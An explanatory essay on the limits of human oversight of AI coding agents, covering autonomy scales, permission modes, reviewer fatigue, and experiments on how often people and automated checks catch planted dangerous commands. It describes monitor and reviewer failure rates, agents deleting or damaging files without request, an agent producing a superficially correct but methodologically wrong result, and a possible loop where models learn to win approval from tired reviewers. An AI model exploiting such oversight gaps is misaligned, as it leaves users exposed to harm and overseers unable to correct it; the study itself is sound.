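# The limits of human oversight of AI agents, and whether fully autonomous agents should be built

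## What is an AI agent, and when is it fully autonomous?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. It can search the web, run code, change files, send messages or place an order, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next one. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and stops. Most current agents use a large language model, the same kind of AI that runs chatbots, to choose their actions.

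Companies began to market agents in earnest at the end of 2024. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and cited a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Programming is the main use so far. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface.

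Human oversight of an agent means that a person checks what it does and can stop it. This gets harder as the number of agents grows. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, while others see legitimate uses for them. Part of that disagreement is about words, and even "agent" has no settled definition. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that people apply the term to everything from programs that respond once to a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps.

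### A coding agent at work

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and it can run any command that the programmer could. Suppose a programmer at an online shop types "fix the failing tests". (Tests are small programs that check whether other code gives the right answer. Here they fail because the shop computes sales tax wrongly.)

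Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps the agent might then take. It runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the faulty code, and runs the tests again. The model chooses these steps itself, since the programmer supplied only the goal. Each step is a tool call. The model writes a request, for example to run a certain command, and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose the next step, and if the tests still fail, the agent repeats the process.

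Now that the tests pass, the agent could deploy the new code, which means putting it on the shop's live website. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the programmer can undo a bad edit, but there is no such copy for actions on remote systems such as databases and live websites.

### Where a person can step in

The programmer can first control the agent by setting its permissions before it starts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings, including Manual mode, in which the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the programmer's place and blocks the ones it judges risky, which by default include deployments to live systems. The programmer can also write rules that always allow or always forbid particular commands.

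Next, in plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes without making them. The programmer can send the plan back, approve it and let the agent run, or approve it and still review every edit. During the work, in Manual mode, the agent stops at each approval prompt until the programmer allows or refuses one action. A programmer who has turned the prompts off can still watch the actions and interrupt. Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, but a typed correction reaches the agent only after the calls already under way have finished.

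The programmer can audit the work afterwards, because Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the programmer's machine. An audit is a good safeguard for a tax bug in a test copy of the shop, but by the time the programmer audits a live deployment, customers have already been affected.

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when an action waits for a person's decision, and "on the loop" when the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. Published definitions of "human in the loop" vary in strictness. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as a system that cannot complete any task without a person's confirmation, while *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) requires only that a person influence most or all of the system's decisions. Manual mode roughly fits the description of a human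 in the loop, while auto mode puts the programmer on the loop, provided the programmer is actually watching.

In a single session, an agent can make edits freely but need a person's approval to deploy. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) recommends a similar split for AI in critical infrastructure, where a person takes control before the system executes any high-consequence decision but only needs the ability to override it when the system is stable.

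In practice, users have moved from approving each action towards monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be, but none of the common reasons it lists for interrupting was that the agent was doing something dangerous. The top two were to supply missing context or corrections and to stop an agent that was slow or hanging. Approving each action was still the default at the time. Auto mode replaced it for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced, and later for interactive use on every plan.

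Suppose the tax tests keep failing because old records clutter a database, and the agent issues a command to delete them. An automatic monitor may send the programmer an alert, which is a notice that the command looks dangerous, or it may escalate, which means holding the command and letting the programmer decide. If the database is a scratch copy, the deletion is safe and the monitor has raised a false alarm. If the database holds the shop's real orders and the deletion goes ahead, the result is a miss, whether the monitor failed to flag the command or the programmer approved it without reading it.

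Claude Code's auto mode sends few decisions to the user. Approval prompts return after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog gives illustrative figures for the same idea in the company's coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch, and get no extra review. An automated reviewer judges the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent finds a safer route for four of those seven, and the other three reach the user. These figures measure how often a person has to decide something. They don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, so they can't be used to calculate the reviewer's miss rate.

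### Able and permitted

What an agent can do is different from what people permit it to do, though much careless discussion of autonomy confuses the two. Somebody at the shop gave the agent the password to the order database, and somebody chose to let it delete records without asking. The model's skill at programming didn't determine either choice.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode sets where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. A user can turn off every approval prompt but keep the sandbox, so the agent still can't reach a live website. A user can also give the agent full access to the machine but require approval before each risky command.

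In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, most of them at an ExxonMobil technology company, turned the distinction into two five-level scales. One grades what an agent can technically do, whoever deploys it. The other grades how much autonomy an organisation authorises, which can be lower than the capability level but not higher. Advanced coding agents sit at the fourth capability level, so a company could in principle let one pursue a goal with nobody approving individual steps. It could also hold the same agent to the third level of permission, where actions need a person's approval, a way to reverse them, or some other means of limiting the damage. Whether an action can be reversed depends heavily on the environment, since changes committed to version-controlled code can be undone but control commands sent to a chemical process cannot. Zheng and colleagues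 expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three levels of permission.

Some ways of setting an agent's permissions are more reliable than others. A programmer can type "don't push" (do not upload the code) into the conversation, and Claude Code's automated check will treat that as a reason to block the upload. But in a long session the software condenses earlier messages to save space, and the instruction can be lost. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a rule that denies the command.

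### Three scales of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, grade agents by what the model controls in a program. The lowest level is a simple processor, where the program only prints the model's output. In a router, the model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote. In a tool call, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. In a multi-step agent, the model also decides whether to continue and what to do next. The highest level is the "fully autonomous agent", which writes new code and runs it.

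Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at new code because, up to the multi-step agent, developers control what code the agent can use and can prevent some dangers in advance, for instance by blocking contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw. They use the scale to support their argument that risk to people rises with the control people give up. In their table, an agent reaches the top level if it creates and executes new code, but in the text, it must also do so "beyond predefined constraints" to be fully autonomous.

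*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades agents' autonomy by the role left to the user. At Level 1 the user is an operator. A programmer, for example, does the planning while the agent suggests lines of code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, and the programmer can take over the agent's work at any time. At Level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for direction and feedback. At Level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck, or needs approval for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

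On this view, autonomy is a design decision. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. The user can be another agent. If one agent hands work to another and approves its risky steps, the second agent is at Level 4, even if no person is involved. The essay also proposes certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy level.

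*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale from Zeigler's 1990 work on intelligent control. A Level 1 system achieves objectives that someone has set. A Level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment. A Level 3 system develops its own objectives, and it is fully autonomous if it also lacks responsible human oversight.

Suppose the shop's coding agent runs twice. In the first run, it works on a copy of the code in a sealed test environment with no network. In the second, it has the programmer's full credentials for the live website and the order database. The runs are otherwise the same. The agent works without approval prompts, and the programmer can only read the log or switch the agent off.

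| Scale | What it grades | Sealed test environment | Live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model controls in the program | Fully autonomous by their table; not by their text, since the sealed environment is a predefined constraint | Fully autonomous |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The role left to the user | Level 5, fully autonomous | Level 5, fully autonomous |
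| Adewumi and colleagues | Who sets the objectives | Level 2, not fully autonomous | Level 2, not fully autonomous |

Moving the agent from a sealed copy to the real orders is the change that matters most to the shop's customers, but it changes the agent's position on only one of the scales, and only if one follows the text. The Knight essay does treat the two runs differently in its advice, since it accepts that Level 5 may be justified where the agent cannot affect the outside world.

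A single approval prompt before deployments shifts things again. The agent drops to Level 4 on the Knight scale. In Mitchell and colleagues' table it stays where it was, because it still writes and runs code, although by their text an agent under some human control is only semi-autonomous. For Adewumi and colleagues nothing changes, since the programmer set the objective all along. (One could object that an agent which breaks "fix the failing tests" into smaller goals is already setting objectives of its own. On that reading nearly every agent would reach Level 3, and the scale would stop sorting them.)

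The scales can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent issues refunds all day through one fixed payment tool, and nobody is in a position to intervene. It writes no code, so Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a multi-step agent, one level below full autonomy, but it is at the top level of the Knight scale.

So two people can both say that nobody should build fully autonomous agents and mean different machines. Someone who uses Mitchell and colleagues' table is objecting to a kind of coding agent that programmers use every day. Under Adewumi and colleagues' definition, a person could accept that agent and object to one that chooses its own ends unsupervised. The same confusion affects factual claims. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a September survey of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is hard to reconcile with Mitchell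 and colleagues' table.

For questions about oversight, the most useful definition of a fully autonomous agent is one that decides what to do and does it, with no person able in practice to check or stop it. The agent in the sealed environment is not fully autonomous by this definition, because the programmer can inspect its work and throw it away before any of it reaches the shop. The agent with live credentials is harder to classify. It has an off-switch, but if it can delete the order records before the programmer has read the line in the log, the switch can't prevent the deletion.

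## Why do human reviewers stop noticing problems?

When an agent asks before deleting the shop's order records, the programmer can save them only by reading the request and noticing what is wrong with it, perhaps after approving forty harmless requests the same afternoon. Long before there were AI agents, psychologists studied radar observers, radiologists, doctors and chemical plant operators in this position, and found several reasons why attention fails. Which reasons matter most depends on whether the person is answering approval prompts or watching a log.

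### Repeated warnings

People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling, though it fell less for warnings whose appearance changed. A weaker brain response doesn't prove a worse decision, since someone can barely glance at a familiar warning and still click the right button.

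*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

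Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations. One was overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other was desensitisation, in which clinicians respond to an alert when it is new but respond less over the following months.

The records fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (14% instead of 20%, for example). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

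To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders from their launch, and responses to just one peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccine, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season, so the decline may not reflect desensitisation. They also cite an earlier trial in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence that clinicians respond less to an alert over time is therefore mixed, but there is stronger evidence that they respond less when they receive too many alerts. Neither finding shows how many dismissals were mistakes, because nobody checked which alerts deserved attention.

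Besides dismissing alerts, some hospital staff have deliberately disabled alarms, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review that covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty of the studies reported negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. Part of the problem is that alerts interrupt people who are focused on something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician describes opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about something else. A programmer who gets an approval prompt while thinking about a tax bug is in a similar position. In both cases, the quickest way to clear the screen is usually to let the action go ahead.

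### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, describes his experiments, in which people watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments have found the same pattern, known as the vigilance decrement.

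People who miss signals are often still paying attention. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a signal from the background, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. In many vigilance experiments, sensitivity holds steady but the criterion rises, because after a long stretch in which almost nothing happens, people expect nothing to happen. Sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with fast events or a heavy load on memory, and reviewing an agent's action log tends to involve both.

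Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In a study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours and took longer to notice signals as the session went on. Another FAA report describes an experiment in which people rarely missed a signal in three hours and slowed by only about a second. The experimenters thought such a small decline wouldn't matter in most real systems. It might matter with an agent, which can issue and complete a delete command within that second.

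An approval prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, whereas a radar blip soon disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast for medical scans, which stay visible until the radiologist moves on. But even unlimited time doesn't stop people from missing problems when those problems are rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by slipping 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the mammograms slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session.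 In the session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

The session also differed from the clinic in that its readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues admit this, but they point out that staff would notice if someone filled a real clinic with cancer cases. They also argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

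A rough calculation suggests that greater caution about reporting cancer doesn't fully explain why the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic. Sensitivity is usually measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of cancers flagged, F is the share of healthy cases flagged, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The radiologists flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, and their d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. If only their caution had changed, a 30% miss rate should have come with false alarms on about 10% of healthy cases rather than 20%. With 50 cases of each kind, this is far from conclusive, but it would fit with people giving up the search too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had never looked at the area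 around the cancer in more than a third of misses.

Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so its reviewer is also looking for something rare. The 30% figure can't be assumed to apply to reviewing agents, though, because reading a command is a different skill from reading a scan.

### The ironies of automation

Each of these experiments gave people something to look for. An operator who takes over a failing system also has to know how to respond to the failure. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice this requires. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

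Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator then needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

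Someone who only watches a system also loses track of what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to step in hasn't had that preparation and must act on very little information. In the shop, a programmer who has let the agent work for two hours may not remember which database it is connected to when a request to clear some old records appears.

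Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work, wrote that after about half an hour people can't effectively watch a display where little happens. Automatic alarms can monitor the display instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Also, if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

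Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. She drew on earlier studies of skill and vigilance but ran no experiments, and she based her point about losing track on how operators behaved in control rooms. She accepted that some failures happen too fast for any human to respond. For those she wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought the process should not be built if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

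### How developers check their agents

Coding agents have now put many programmers in the position of Bainbridge's operators. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The developers did most of their checking afterwards, and found it hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how the code fitted together just to change a font size. When developers asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to repeat the whole review because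 the agent might have changed other things too.

So they took shortcuts. Many assumed the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought nobody would need to read the code at all if the tests were good enough. (But if the shop's test contains the wrong tax rate, code that passes it is wrong too.) Others skimmed the agent's summaries and function names for anything odd.

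Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues read this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when their answers matched, although two models can easily make the same mistake. These accounts are weak evidence of automation bias, because interviews can't establish whether the code was wrong. To measure the bias, researchers would have to plant errors and count how many people accepted them.

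One developer, however, read and approved every line of serious code, because colleagues would expect answers about it in meetings. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the others' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone could check, rather than laziness. That seems fair, but a shortcut that is usually sensible can still let through a rare serious error.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how reviewers can miss a problem. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they examined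 its method, they found that it had used data from only one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed.

The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with another set of flies. He also described an error that is harder to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment.

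Passi and Singh argue that better agents will make such failures rarer but harder to notice, because people become less vigilant when a system is usually right. Their fieldwork wasn't designed to measure this, though the mammogram results give reason to expect it.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) bring this work together in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that current agents damage the abilities people need to supervise them. It is a position paper with no new experiment. Mitchell and Ghosh are two of the Hugging Face researchers who developed the five-level scale of autonomy. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews and the laboratory fieldwork, so those two studies and this paper shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another.

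Their explanation begins with the agent user's two jobs, which are to get a task done and to judge whether each step is safe. A plant operator, by contrast, is there to look after the plant. The user's two aims conflict whenever a careful check would delay the work. This is plain from how the products work, and the developers' accounts support it.

Reviewers also have far too much to read. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log. Reading the log to check the two city names in the answer would take about half an hour.

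The claim that reviewers' skills decay has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost expertise, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", but this goes beyond most of the evidence, which concerns people who hand work over to AI. A reviewer who checks an agent's work closely might keep a skill that an essay writer loses. The conclusion is still plausible, because the person who hands work to an agent is usually the one who reviews it. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same reviewers for months and measure which problems they catch.

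The most worrying part of the diagnosis is a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success and uses it to train the next version, that version would produce more such plans, and users would scrutinise them even less. This could happen without any developer intending it, because the training rewards approval instead of the correct, checked actions the developer wants.

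Evidence supports parts of the loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they call the loop as a whole "potential" and give no example of a deployed agent that learned to get past tired reviewers this way. They also mention that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI models, which they take as a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. The shift should also weaken the loop, though, because fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data.

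### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that this problem is temporary. According to this objection, people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they may learn the same about agents, and designing around beginners' habits would be a mistake.

Their best reply is that the comparison with search engines fails, because a search engine returns a page and lets the user decide what to do with it, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to authorise a step in a plan that is already under way. One could add that users usually notice a bad search result within seconds, but someone who wrongly approves a deletion may not find out for weeks, which makes it slower to learn from the mistake.

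Their other replies are weaker. They point to growing numbers of users who report trouble staying attentive, but we would expect the same reports if the trouble were temporary. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up, and cite evidence that training models to reason better makes them invent false information about their tools more often. That evidence is a reason to expect new kinds of error, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to spot them.

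The older research partly supports the objection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady through the session. But dangerous agent actions don't all look alike, so it's unclear what a reviewer would practise on. The radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers had between five and 30 years' experience in breast imaging, which suggests that experience alone doesn't stop people from missing rare things.

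The developers in the interviews had adapted in other ways. They had learned to split work into small pieces, agree a plan first and forbid certain actions in advance, which probably prevents some errors. They had also learned to trust the plan and the tests. Users will probably keep getting better at deciding what to hand to an agent, but there is much less reason to expect them to get better at reading the four-hundredth approval prompt. Mitchell and colleagues put their hopes in changes to the software and the workplace, such as deliberate pauses and rotating reviewers, rather than in users trying harder.

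## How often do people catch a dangerous agent action?

Many programmers turn approval prompts off. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, experienced Claude Code users did this about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more. Together, these findings fit a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it at least as well as they fit growing neglect.

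A programmer who approves every edit has little need to interrupt the agent, because it already stops at each prompt, but one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to correct anything. So if programmers moved from approving to monitoring, we would expect approvals to fall and interruptions to rise. Such a move needn't be careless, since a programmer who keeps the live shop's password away from the agent, agrees on a plan and reads the finished code may well be safer than one who clicks through sixty prompts.

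Anthropic saw a similar pattern in agents that its customers had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls showed some human involvement. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, 67% did, perhaps because approving every step is less practical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks come mainly from experienced users. Only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible (an email to a customer, for example), so a person who reviews the work afterwards can usually repair it. But a busy agent can quickly make a thousand calls, and at that rate about eight of them would look irreversible.

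The 87% and 67% are upper bounds, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes saw a person's involvement where there was none. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to test and review, so people in other fields may not manage the same shift. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to step back as their confidence in an agent grew, and several skipped the reasoning it displayed because reading it took too long. Programmers can therefore change how they supervise an agent and also check less. Usage figures don't measure how many dangerous actions people catch. Measuring that requires tests in which someone deliberately plants a dangerous action.

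### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous agent action in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's automated check.

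The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). The margin of error for the testers' refusal rate is about two percentage points either way.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. That looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start. Fatigue within the session is also only a small part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

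Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both, and stopped a command if either the person or the check objected, would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Human review of every command would have added 0.6 percentage points to the result of the check alone.

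If the testers' misses were unrelated to the check's misses, the testers should have caught about 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 16. They caught only six (5%), presumably because some commands looked harmless to both. Human review therefore added less to the automated check than it would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the check in place. They might become even less careful because they knew about the check, or do better if it left them only a few commands to judge. The experiment didn't test either arrangement.

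### How far to trust the 13.6%

The experiment probably understates how much owners catch, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. A programmer whose own order records are at stake has more reason to read the prompt. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real dangerous commands can look routine. The testers also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful or just more eager to finish the coding task.

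Each tester saw only one planted command, which is realistic because dangerous commands are rare. But this means the experiment can't show whether the catches came from a few consistently careful reviewers or from many who were occasionally lucky. A company that could identify the careful ones might get much better results from them.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands or say how often the testers refused harmless ones. Without that rate, we can't tell whether they were bad at recognising danger or just reluctant to refuse anything. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result in the post that announced auto mode as the default. On his blog the next day, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more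 independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks.

Even if people who owned the code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 54%, well below the check's rate. Only a very large bias could reverse the result for the kind of reviewing that the testers did.

Slow, deliberate reviewing may work better. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits the experiment only if the reviewer behaves very differently from the average tester.

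### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

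This comparison is more realistic than the experiment because users were working on their own projects. But it covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions were also flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Something like this could happen if the systems also flagged attempts that the automated check then blocked. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits.

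Many users with manual approval don't approve every command. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. So some of the harm in manually approved sessions may have come from commands that no one was asked to approve.

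*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information (a few reports involved both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports leave out every case in which a reviewer stopped the damage, so they can't show how often reviewers catch dangerous actions, but they suggest that switched-off prompts cause more trouble than uninformative ones.

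### Reviewers who caught more

Independent experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each volunteer saw 12 requests, six of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests obviously broke a rule, such as by sending data to a forbidden recipient. Others were dangerous only because of something the agent had done earlier. In one example, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the file name looks ordinary.

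Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action refused 57%, and those who were given the user's original instructions and a full log as well refused 68%. For a fourth group, Hossain and colleagues rearranged the same facts to spell out the consequence ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), and that group refused 76%.

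They also refused more of the safe requests, 14% compared with 8% for the conventional prompt, so part of the improvement could be due to caution. But they were also better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones. Their d′, the sensitivity measure used for the radiologists, was about 1.8 with the display that spelled out consequences, compared with 1.3 for the conventional prompt. Most of the gain came from having more information. The extra gain from rearranging that information was small enough that it could be due to chance.

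Better review also took longer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds when the prompt spelled out the consequences. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven, and only about 6% of the actions that the task required. They spent an average of eight seconds on each decision.

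| Experiment | Share of actions that were unsafe or unrequested | Unsafe or unrequested actions refused | Safe or required actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences spelled out | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

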